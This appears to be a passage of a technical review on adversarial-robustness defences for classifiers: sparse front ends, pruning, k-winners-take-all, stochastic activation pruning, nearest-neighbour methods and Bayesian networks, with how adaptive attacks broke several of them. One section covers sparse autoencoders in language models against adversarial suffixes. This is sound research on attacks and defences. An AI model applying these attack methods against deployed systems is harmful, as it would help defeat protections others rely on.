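Sparsity helps less against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks. Robustness to l2 attacks is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. If all the weights are the same size, removing half of them lowers ‖w‖₂ by only 29%, so the classifier becomes less robust if |w·x| falls by more than 29%. Guo, Zhang and colleagues observed this difference in linear classifiers for handwritten digits (*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, 2018). Pruning made the classifiers more accurate under l-infinity attacks, but the average l2 change needed to fool a classifier of 1s and 7s fell slightly in the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001.

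The front end works well against l-infinity attacks on a linear classifier. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 98.64% to 0.25%. With a front end that kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, accuracy was 95.37% against an attacker who knew about it. The group's earlier paper, *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), reported 94.62% at a budget of 0.25, while clean accuracy rose from 98.20% to 98.59%. The 94.62% figure may be too high, because the later paper found that at large budgets the perturbation changes which coefficients survive, so the attack often targets the wrong set of patterns.

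### Why the argument weakens for deep networks

Most units in a modern network are ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function w(x)·x − b(x), whose weights depend on which units are on. If a perturbation e switches some of them, the output changes by

w(x+e)·e + [ (w(x+e) − w(x))·x − (b(x+e) − b(x)) ]

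The first term is the same as in the linear case, and the front end reduces it. The bracket contains the effect of the units that switched. The K/N argument does not limit this effect, because the bracket multiplies the change in weights by the whole image x, which is not small. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that few units switch during each small step of an attack. They also point out that an attacker may do better by starting from a random point and switching many units at once.

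Their results for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits fit this account. At a budget of 0.2, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 5.12%. A front end that kept 3.5% of the coefficients raised this to 61.04%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 98.97%. The gain is large but much smaller than for the linear classifier, though the budgets also differ.

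This was a serious adaptive test that computed gradients through the front end in three ways, and the 61.04% comes from the most damaging one. The same kind of attack without random restarts had left accuracy at about 75%, so the result depended heavily on the amount of searching. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported no gradient-free attack and no results on colour photographs.

A front end can also learn its patterns from the training images. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which the images vary most, but each pattern usually involves every pixel. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared PCA with sparse PCA, in which each pattern uses only about 5% of the pixels, and fed 100 to 200 coefficients into a small network. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1, the sparse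 version kept more than 95% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, while the ordinary version fell below 80%. At 0.2, the sparse version kept about 70% and the ordinary version fell close to chance.

For a linear classifier on top of the patterns, Steunou and colleagues prove a certified radius equal to the margin divided by the l1 norm of the combined weights, the same ratio as before. They acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee a larger margin. They also claim a similar benefit for l2 attacks, but their theory gives little support for this. Every pattern in their formulation has length 1, with or without sparsity, so their general l2 bound cannot be tighter for sparse PCA than for ordinary PCA.

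Both front ends are linear, so PGD can compute exact gradients through the whole classifier. Steunou and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps. They also ran the gradient-free Square Attack on a two-class task with greyscale images of aeroplanes and frogs, where sparse PCA did only slightly better than ordinary PCA. They did not run the full AutoAttack or compare the defence with adversarial training. The experiments show that sparse PCA is a better front end than ordinary PCA on easy tasks, but not that it competes with established defences.

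### The robust sparse Fourier transform

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposes a preprocessing step to defend against l0 attacks, which alter only a few pixels. It represents the image as a sum of wave patterns that each span the whole image. A natural image needs only a few of these waves, while altering a few pixels slightly changes the coefficients of nearly all of them. An algorithm repeatedly keeps only the waves with the largest coefficients and rebuilds the image from them, which should gradually remove the alterations. The classifier then labels the rebuilt image.

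Bafna and colleagues prove that the algorithm approximates the original wave coefficients even if an attacker chooses the altered pixels. The proof does not cover the label, and the remaining error may still be enough to fool the classifier. Their experiments did not rule this out either, because they attacked the classifier without the front end and then checked whether the front end repaired the resulting images.

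The defence reportedly kept more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker changed 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues thought this improbable, because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to change how people label a digit. They found that every step of the algorithm was already differentiable, so they rewrote it in a library that computes gradients automatically and ran an existing l0 attack on the front end and classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the defence had added no measurable robustness.

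### Pruning the weights

Guo and colleagues tested pruning on two small networks for handwritten digits and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10. They trained ten copies of each design, removed the smallest weights, retrained the rest, and repeated the cycle until very few weights remained. After each round they measured accuracy under single-step l-infinity attacks and the average l2 change needed to fool the network.

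Unlike the linear classifiers, the deep networks became more robust on both measures as they were pruned, until they had too few weights left and robustness fell sharply. Robustness sometimes began to fall before clean accuracy did. For example, a published version of the digit network LeNet-5 with 99.07% of its weights removed had 67.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 78.9% for the full network. The average l2 change needed to fool it was 1.74, compared with 2.72 for the full network.

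They found a similar peak when they made the activations sparse by adding a penalty on the weights during training. The table gives the share of units feeding the last layer that are off, along with results at an l-infinity budget of 0.1:

| Network | Units off (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under one-step attack (%) | Average l2 change to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25 | 98.20 | 28.62 | 1.32 |
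| LeNet-300-100 | 75.92 | 98.27 | 39.93 | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.22 | 97.96 | 20.98 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26 | 99.11 | 73.88 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.54 | 99.19 | 77.29 | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.64 | 99.10 | 67.41 | 2.08 |

Clean accuracy varies by less than a third of a percentage point for each network, while accuracy under attack varies by 10 to 19 points. Anyone who compresses a network and checks only its clean accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of robustness.

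The theory behind these experiments relies on a limit to how fast the network's output can change. The prediction is safe within a distance equal to the gap between the two highest class scores divided by this maximum rate of change. Guo and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the rate falls as more weights become zero. But the bound can fall without the true rate falling as much, and pruning can shrink the gap.

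The evidence that pruning works as a defence is weak because the l-infinity attacks took only one step. PGD would probably lower the accuracy in every row of the table. Guo and colleagues mention two other experimental papers from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning and robustness.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) compares an undefended full network with one that has 80% of its weights removed, using two collections of pictures in several styles. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and PGD, with no adaptive attack. The pruned network was more accurate under attack at nearly every budget, and the gap was widest at medium budgets. At the largest budgets, accuracy was at its lowest for both networks, so they differed little. The results suggest that pruning can make attacks less effective, but not that it comes close to adversarial training.

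Other researchers start with a network that is already robust, usually through adversarial training, and prune it to make it smaller without losing that robustness. For a device with little memory, this is a more realistic use of pruning than relying on it to create robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed these methods, sorted them by when and how they prune, and retested them on a common benchmark. They found that the complexity of the methods and the limits of earlier tests had made fair comparison difficult.

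### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The number k is a fixed share γ of the layer's size, and γ = 0.1 gave the best results.

Suppose a layer produces 5.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.30, and k is 2. The layer passes on 5.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If the attacker raises the third value by 0.02, the layer passes on 5.00, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. If the next layer gives these outputs the weights 1, 1, −1 and 1, their weighted sum falls from 7.01 to 2.98. Later layers can turn this drop into a completely different pattern of active units. A ReLU never causes such a large jump from a tiny change, because its output is close to zero when it switches.

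The jumps were meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer with random weights, a small change to the input is very likely to change the set of winners. Training still works because a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the average loss changes smoothly. Training was slow when γ, the share of winners, was below 0.2, so Xiao and colleagues started with a larger share and reduced it in small steps.

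They knew that other defences based on gradient masking had failed, but argued that theirs was different. They knew of no smooth function that could replace the rule in a BPDA attack, and expected the errors of any replacement to build up from layer to layer.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under attack. The k-winners version had 13.1%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 89.3% instead of 92.9%. With adversarial training added, its claimed robust accuracy was 50.0% (50.7% in the preprint), compared with 43.6% in the preprint for adversarial training with ReLUs.

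The preprint also checks for gradient masking, whose usual warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. The k-winners network had 62.6% accuracy against images prepared on a different network, far more than under white-box attacks, which seemed to rule out this sign. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that this transfer attack was weak and not adaptive, and that the tests did not include an attacker who could query the defended network.

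Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the scores near a test image showed why. Even within a 0.1% change to the image, the scores stayed almost constant between sudden jumps. The gradient gives the slope of only one of these tiny flat regions, so it gives almost no information about the loss elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

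At each stage, the successful attack repeatedly draws random noise δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, adds it to one copy of the image and subtracts it from another, and averages the gradients of the loss over 20,000 such copies. Much of the effect of individual jumps cancels out, leaving the general direction in which the loss rises, so the attacker does not need a smooth replacement for the rule. A full attack takes 100 stages, or two million gradients per image, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a test.

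Accuracy fell to 0% for the network without adversarial training and to 0.16% for the network with it. The k-winners rule had therefore removed the protection that adversarial training normally gives, probably because PGD had found only weak examples for the network to learn from.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched units off at random while the network was running. They compared the problem to a game in which a player gains by being unpredictable. The method works on a trained network without retraining.

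Each draw selects unit j, whose output is hⱼ, with probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hᵢ|. After r draws with replacement, the unit has been selected at least once with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. A selected unit passes on hⱼ / qⱼ, and any other unit passes on zero. Dividing by qⱼ keeps the unit's average output equal to hⱼ.

For example, a layer with outputs 6, 3 and 1 has selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After four draws, the units survive with probabilities of about 97%, 76% and 34%. The weakest unit is usually off, but when it survives, its output rises from 1 to about 2.9. With more draws, more units survive and the network behaves more like the original, which makes it more accurate but also more predictable.

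Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, mostly with single-step attacks that used gradients averaged over the method's randomness. They also added it to an adversarially trained network. This raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%.

Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%, but they had attacked a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the original defence averages its output over many runs, but Carlini's reimplementation did not. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without averaging, the copy had to draw twice as many units as the original, which made it less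 random. Against the correct version, the attack made the network choose a specified wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

Dhillon and Carlini then attacked the same network with the random pruning removed, and tested the resulting images on the defended version. The defended network gave these images the specified wrong label 70% of the time. This was a sign of gradient masking, so they next kept the random pruning when computing the network's output but left it out when computing the gradient. This attack, a form of BPDA, reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031.

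The attack worked because the defence was designed to stay close to the original network, so most of the original's adversarial examples still fooled it. The correction also shows that anyone reimplementing a defence should first reproduce its clean accuracy with the published settings. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both groups had released their code.

### Sparse coding inside language models

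More recent work adds a sparse autoencoder to a trained language model. The autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this defence against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker adds to a prompt.

Suffixes prepared on the original model worked less often on the modified one, and their success rate fell as the autoencoder used fewer features. Placing the autoencoder in an early layer blocked the most attacks but could disturb the model's normal behaviour. It had little effect in late layers. The middle layers offered the best compromise.

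The main evidence comes from attacks transferred between the original and modified models, not from adaptive attacks on the modified model. It shows that the autoencoder disrupts existing suffixes, but an attacker who knows about the autoencoder may be able to find new ones. The k-winners network also resisted adversarial images made using another network, but not a direct attack.

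## Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) stores its labelled training examples. For each new input, it finds the k closest examples and assigns their most common label. If k is 5 and the closest examples have the labels 4, 4, 9, 4 and 9, the input gets the label 4. As a defence, the method relies on an image keeping mostly the same neighbours after a small change.

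### Comparing pixels and comparing features

The simplest version measures the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two images. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) reports 96.7% accuracy with five neighbours on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 98.8% for a small neural network. The method does badly on colour photographs because two pictures of horses can differ in nearly every pixel.

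Most nearest-neighbour defences compare features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes at one of its layers. Images of the same class tend to have similar features even when their pixels differ. However, an attacker can then exploit the network as well as the neighbours' vote, because a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot.

Increasing k, the number of neighbours that vote, should make the vote harder to overturn, but in theory this takes a great many neighbours. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) considers inputs that could belong to either of two classes. If k stays fixed while the training set grows, robustness at these inputs shrinks to zero, because there will eventually be k examples with the other label very close by. The paper proves robustness when k is of the order of √(dn log n), for n examples with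 d values each. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, this is about 23,000 neighbours if constants are ignored, far more than the roughly 6,000 images of each digit. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) argues that a single neighbour can be enough when every input has just one possible label.

### The boundary with one neighbour

Let a be a stored example of the input's own class, b an example of another class, and x an input closer to a. The label changes at points equally far from a and b. These points form a flat boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line that joins them. The distance from x to this boundary is

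(|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

To see why, let t be how far x lies from a in the direction of b. Any sideways distance adds equally to the squared distances from x to a and to b, so it cancels when the first is subtracted from the second. This leaves (|a − b| − t)² − t², or |a − b|² − 2t|a − b|. Dividing by 2|a − b| gives |a − b|/2 − t, the remaining distance to the halfway point.

For example, if a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and x = (1, 0), the formula gives (9 − 1)/8 = 1. This is the distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary, (2, 0).

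The straight line towards b is often not the shortest way across the boundary. From x = (1, 3), the boundary is still one unit away, but an attacker who heads for b travels 1.41 units before crossing the boundary. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, assumed that the straight line was optimal when the classifier uses one neighbour. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that the distance along this line can exceed the shortest distance by any factor.

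With more stored examples, the attacker has to bring x closer to b than to every example of the correct class. A second correct example at (2, 0) would move the boundary to (3, 0), so an input at (1, 0) would be two units from it. For each b, the distance from x to the farthest such boundary is a lower bound on the change needed. The bound may not be exact, because the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions can lie where several boundaries meet.

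Wang and colleagues compute the exact minimum adversarial perturbation by solving a quadratic optimisation problem for each wrong-class example and taking the smallest answer. On MNIST, an average of only 50 out of about 7,600 boundaries affected each solution, which keeps the computation short. Finding the minimum perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. They also found that a one-neighbour classifier had higher robust accuracy than a convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

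Removing some training examples can also make the classifier more robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, remove the fewest examples needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2r apart. Every remaining example is then at least r from the decision boundary, and an input at distance s from its nearest remaining example is at least r − s from the boundary. Finding the smallest set to remove is fast for two classes but NP-hard for three or more, where an approximation is needed.

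In their tests, this "adversarial pruning" consistently improved robustness and beat adversarial training on several datasets. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, with enough data, the pruned classifier approaches the best possible one for the chosen r. Both results depend on a distance measure that separates the classes well, and pixel distance does not do this for photographs.

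### Why more neighbours defeat the exact attack

With k neighbours, the label depends on which k training examples are closest to the input, so the input space divides into one region for each possible set of k nearest examples. With n training examples, the number of regions is at most the number of ways to choose k examples from n. For 2,000 training images, that limit is 2,000 regions with one neighbour, 1.3 billion with three and about 265 trillion with five. Each region can have up to k(n − k) sides. An exact attack would have to find the point closest to the original input in every region with a wrong label.

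Yang and colleagues make the search manageable by trying only the regions that contain nearby training examples from the wrong class. This still finds adversarial examples, but it no longer guarantees the smallest change. The method also cannot attack classifiers that compare features instead of pixels, because their regions have flat sides in feature space but generally not in pixel space.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

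Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched for neighbours at every layer of a network. An adversarial image still resembles its true class at the pixel level, so somewhere between the first layer and the last its features must move towards the wrong class. The neighbours found in the early layers may therefore still have the correct label. The method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and store the output of every layer.
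2. Run the new image through the network and find its 75 nearest training images at each layer.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, about 750 images with known labels that the network did not train on. The label's score is the share of calibration images whose count for their true label is at least as high.
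5. Choose the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sixes, the count for "6" is 10. If 30% of the calibration images have a count of 10 or more, the score for "6" is 0.30. The count for "5" is at least 290, which probably no calibration image reaches, so its score is zero. The prediction is "6" with a credibility of 0.30, so the training data support this prediction less well than they support the predictions for most ordinary images.

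Deep kNN barely changed clean accuracy. On MNIST, an iterated gradient attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.25 reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0.7% and Deep kNN's to 16.8%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest l2 change that makes the network misclassify an input, Deep kNN raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4%. On traffic signs, Deep kNN's accuracy was 13.6% under the gradient attack and 74.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

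Papernot and McDaniel prepared the images against the network alone, so they measured these gains only against an attacker who does not know about the neighbour search. The Carlini–Wagner images only just cross the network's decision boundary, which probably explains why most of their neighbours still had the right label.

They also tried an adaptive attack, which makes the image's first-layer output resemble that of a training image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house-number photographs at 0.1. They argued that the successful images also looked ambiguous, or like the wrong digit, to people. But the attack was poorly suited to this defence, because it imitated one training image at one layer, while the defence counts votes from 75 neighbours at every layer.

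### Searching billions of images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They assumed that a perturbation moves an image away from the set of natural images, and that similar real photographs can stand in for the perturbed image.

A ResNet-50 network reduces the input image to a short list of features, and a fast approximate search finds the 50 database images with the closest features. The same network has already classified every image in the database, so the database needs no human labels. The defence averages the network's predicted probabilities for the 50 neighbours, giving more weight to those classified confidently, because some retrieved images show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

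The attack was PGD with ten steps and an l2 budget of 6% of the image's l2 norm. In the gray-box test, the attacker had access to the ResNet-50 but did not know about the nearest-neighbour search. In the black-box test, the attacker generated the adversarial images using a smaller network.

| Database | Clean accuracy (%) | Gray-box accuracy (%) | Black-box accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
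| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million images | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| 50 billion random social-media images | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| 1 billion social-media images with relevant hashtags | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |

Each doubling of the database raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Relevance also mattered. The billion images with matching hashtags did better than 50 billion random ones, although the larger database also used more compressed features. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy under attack but gave lower accuracy overall.

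Dubey and colleagues then designed an attack that takes the search into account by pushing the image's features away from those of its 50 nearest neighbours. The defence gave only limited robustness when the attacker had the defender's own database. It still worked when the attacker's database had few images in common with the defender's, so the researchers suggest that a defender could rely on the attacker not having the same images.

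That protection depends on a secret that is hard to replace. The attack also ran for only ten steps and fixed its list of neighbours at the start, so a stronger attack might succeed with less overlap.

### Neighbours at a single layer

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, used just one layer of a network they had trained. They replaced the network's final classification step with a vote among the 75 nearest training images and tested this classifier against a white-box attacker. They measured the average l2 change needed to alter the label, so a higher figure means a more robust classifier.

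On MNIST, the vote raised this average from 1.47 to 2.11 for an ordinary network. For an adversarially trained network, the average rose only from 2.91 to 3.04, but clean accuracy also improved, from 94.7% to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10, the average for an adversarially trained ResNet rose from 1.24 to 2.30, and accuracy at the usual l2 budget of 0.5 rose from 68.5% to 74.5%. The average for an ordinary ResNet fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.14, so on CIFAR-10 the vote helped only when the features were already robust.

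A network trained against l-infinity attacks appeared very robust with the neighbour vote added, but this result showed signs of gradient masking. A slower attack that used only the final labels found much smaller changes that fooled the classifier, averaging about 2.0 over the first hundred test images.

### Pulling the input towards the wrong neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier's vote changes abruptly and has no useful gradient, so an attacker needs a smooth replacement, as in BPDA. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the labels of all training examples, each with a weight that falls quickly with distance from the input. This approximates a classifier that uses one neighbour, but not a majority vote among many.

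The 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner selects a few training images as guides, half from a wrong class and half from the correct one. It looks for the change δ that minimises

Σᵢ max{ wᵢ(|gᵢ − (x + δ)|² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c|δ|²

Here gᵢ is a guide, and wᵢ is 1 if the guide is from the wrong class and −1 if it is from the correct one. The distance η is how far the altered image is from its k-th nearest neighbour, and Δ is a tiny margin that prevents ties. Wrong-class guides add to the sum until they are close enough to be counted in the vote, and correct-class guides add to it until they are too far away to be counted. The last term keeps the change small, and the attacker tries several values of c to find the best balance.

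As the image moves, its neighbours change, so the attack regularly updates η and the guides. It also restarts from nearby images of wrong classes. For Deep kNN, it adds the same sum across all layers and computes the gradient through the network. The 2019 version in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* used only wrong-class guides and kept them fixed.

On a task with 2,000 training images of 3s and 5s, the new gradient attack took about five minutes. With five neighbours, it found an average change of 3.09, while the approximate search of Yang and colleagues took 44 hours and found 3.25. With one neighbour, where the exact minimum is known to be 2.48, the gradient attack found 2.75. Its results can therefore overstate the defence's robustness by about 11%, even in this easiest case.

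### What the stronger attacks left

Even the 2019 version lowered Deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST from 98.8% to 17.4% at an l-infinity budget of 0.2, while Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack left it at 88.9%. Plain kNN on pixels kept 85.1% under the same kind of attack, which suggests that the learned features were the weak point. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to approximate the neighbour vote and ran an ordinary gradient attack through it, which reduced Deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST to about 6%.

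Sitawarin and Wagner compared the defences on MNIST by the average l2 change needed to fool them, using 100 correctly classified test images for each model. The figures for the two networks without a neighbour vote come from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Average change, 2019 attack | Average change, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 98.78 | – | 1.40 |
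| Adversarially trained network | 96.47 | – | 2.83 |
| Plain kNN on pixels | 96.71 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 98.77 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer kNN | 99.10 | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer kNN, adversarially trained features | 98.71 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme | 98.38 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| The same scheme, adversarially trained features | 96.80 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

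Plain kNN and the single-layer version with adversarially trained features looked better than adversarial training under the older attack, but no defence matched adversarial training under the newer one. Adding a neighbour vote to adversarially trained features raised clean accuracy but lowered the average change in all three cases. Deep kNN on ordinary features kept a modest advantage over the normal network without losing clean accuracy, while Dubey and colleagues' scheme did slightly worse than no defence.

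Sitawarin and Wagner reimplemented that scheme on MNIST with equal weights for all neighbours, and did not test it at its intended scale, on ImageNet. They say they cannot conclude that it will necessarily fail there. But their attack is clearly stronger than those in the original paper, so that paper's ImageNet figures are not good evidence of white-box robustness either. The tests also did not cover CIFAR-10, the dataset with the largest reported gain for the single-layer version.

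Credibility scores give some extra protection, but rejecting images with low scores turns the defence into a detector. Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting images with credibility below 0.1 lowered clean accuracy on MNIST to 91.2%, and 28% of the adversarial images at a budget of 0.2 still passed. Their attack was not designed to raise credibility. When they later required every neighbour to come from the wrong class, the average l2 change rose to 4.03, which is clearly visible. This attack therefore needs a larger change to raise the score, though a better choice of guides might reduce it.

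### Training the features for the vote

In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested Deep kNN on CIFAR-10 with five neighbours per layer. Their attack uses a smooth loss that compares how similar the image is to nearby examples of its own class with how similar it is to nearby examples of all the other classes. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack lowered the accuracy of a vote at one layer of an adversarially trained network to 36.7%. Accuracy had stayed just over 50% under the two earlier gradient attacks, one of which was AdvKNN.

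The same loss is a useful addition to adversarial training, though not a replacement for it. When the two were combined, the network learned to keep attacked images close to their own class, and accuracy under the new attack rose to 43.6%. The accuracy of the network's ordinary output under PGD also rose, from 31.7% to 40.4%.

*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) presents a method for retrieving training images that help to explain a model's decision. The method does not require choosing a feature layer, and it finds good matches for noisy inputs more reliably than ordinary distance measures do. However, robustness to noise does not imply robustness to adversarial attacks.

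### A guarantee for one neighbour

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features can be proved robust to small input changes if the network limits how far those changes move the features. Suppose that changing the input by δ moves its features by at most L|δ|, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Some networks are built to keep L small. Let d_same be the distance in feature space from the input to the nearest example of its own class, and d_other the distance to the nearest example of any other class.

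After the change, d_same can have grown by at most L|δ|, and d_other can have shrunk by at most L|δ|. The label cannot change as long as

d_same + L|δ| < d_other − L|δ|

so the certified radius is (d_other − d_same) / (2L). On raw pixels L is 1. For the input at (1, 0) in the earlier example, the distances are 1 and 3 and the radius is 1, which is exact. For the input at (1, 3) they are about 3.16 and 4.24, so the radius is only 0.54, although the boundary is one unit away. The bound is exact only when the input lies on the line between the two examples.

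In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner proved this bound for L = 1 and applied it to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. With first-layer features, the average certified radius on MNIST was 0.86 and clean accuracy was 97.0%. The guarantee covered 80% of test images at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 36% at a budget of 1. An attack on the same classifier needed an average change of 1.82, so the smallest change that fools the classifier is, on average, between 0.86 and 1.82.

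Raw pixels gave a better guarantee than any layer of the network, with an average radius of 0.96 and clean accuracy of 96.8%. The radius fell to 0.39 at the deepest layer tested, while clean accuracy rose only to 97.5%. A network with L = 1 can shrink distances between images but not stretch them, and each layer brought the classes closer together. For photographs, where pixel distances are a poor guide to the label, the method would need a network that separates the classes without shrinking the distances between them.

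## Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages the predictions made with many sets of weights that all fit the training data, whereas ordinary training produces a single set. As a defence, it relies on these predictions differing on altered images, so that a perturbation that fools the network with one set of weights fails with most of the others.

### The posterior and how to approximate it

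The designer first chooses a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that describes which values are plausible before training. The likelihood p(D|w) measures how well a network with those weights predicts the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after training:

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) · p(w)

To classify an input x, the BNN draws n sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting probabilities:

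p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y|x, wᵢ)

If three networks drawn from the posterior give the class "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the Bayesian neural network averages these to 0.7. Ensembles of separately trained networks also average predictions, but their members are not draws from a posterior.

Computing the exact posterior of a neural network is infeasible because it requires an integral over every possible combination of weights. Designers therefore use approximations, which differ greatly in accuracy and in how much computation they need.

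Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights like a ball rolling over a landscape, guided by gradients computed on the full training set, and records its position at intervals as a sample. With enough steps, the samples follow the true posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the gold standard. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Even for handwritten digits, they used only 10,000 training images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100.

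Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts q to maximise

E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. The method works for large networks, but it doubles the number of values to store, because each weight has a mean and a spread. It also treats the weights as independent, which is a poor assumption for convolutional layers, and often understates the uncertainty.

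Monte Carlo dropout needs the fewest extra resources of the three methods. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off units at random. If the designer leaves it on after training, each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units, and the average of the passes roughly approximates the Bayesian prediction. The method adds no weights, but like the other two it needs many passes per prediction. Feng and colleagues used 100.

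### The argument that gradients cancel

The best theoretical argument for BNNs is in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020). It assumes that real images occupy only a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training data determine the network's behaviour on this surface but not in directions that leave it.

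For example, suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in all real data. A network with the score g(x₁) + c·x₂ then fits the data equally well for any value of c. An attacker who raises x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5 if c is 5 and lowers it by 0.5 if c is −5. If the prior gives these two values of c equal probability, the posterior does too, so their slopes cancel in the average.

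Carbone and colleagues extend this to neural networks in three steps:

1. With unlimited data and width, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss therefore has no slope along the manifold, and any gradient that remains points away from it at a right angle.
2. For every such network there is another that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the opposite gradient.
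3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

They concluded that gradient-based attacks must fail against a BNN in this limit, even though each network in the average may be vulnerable.

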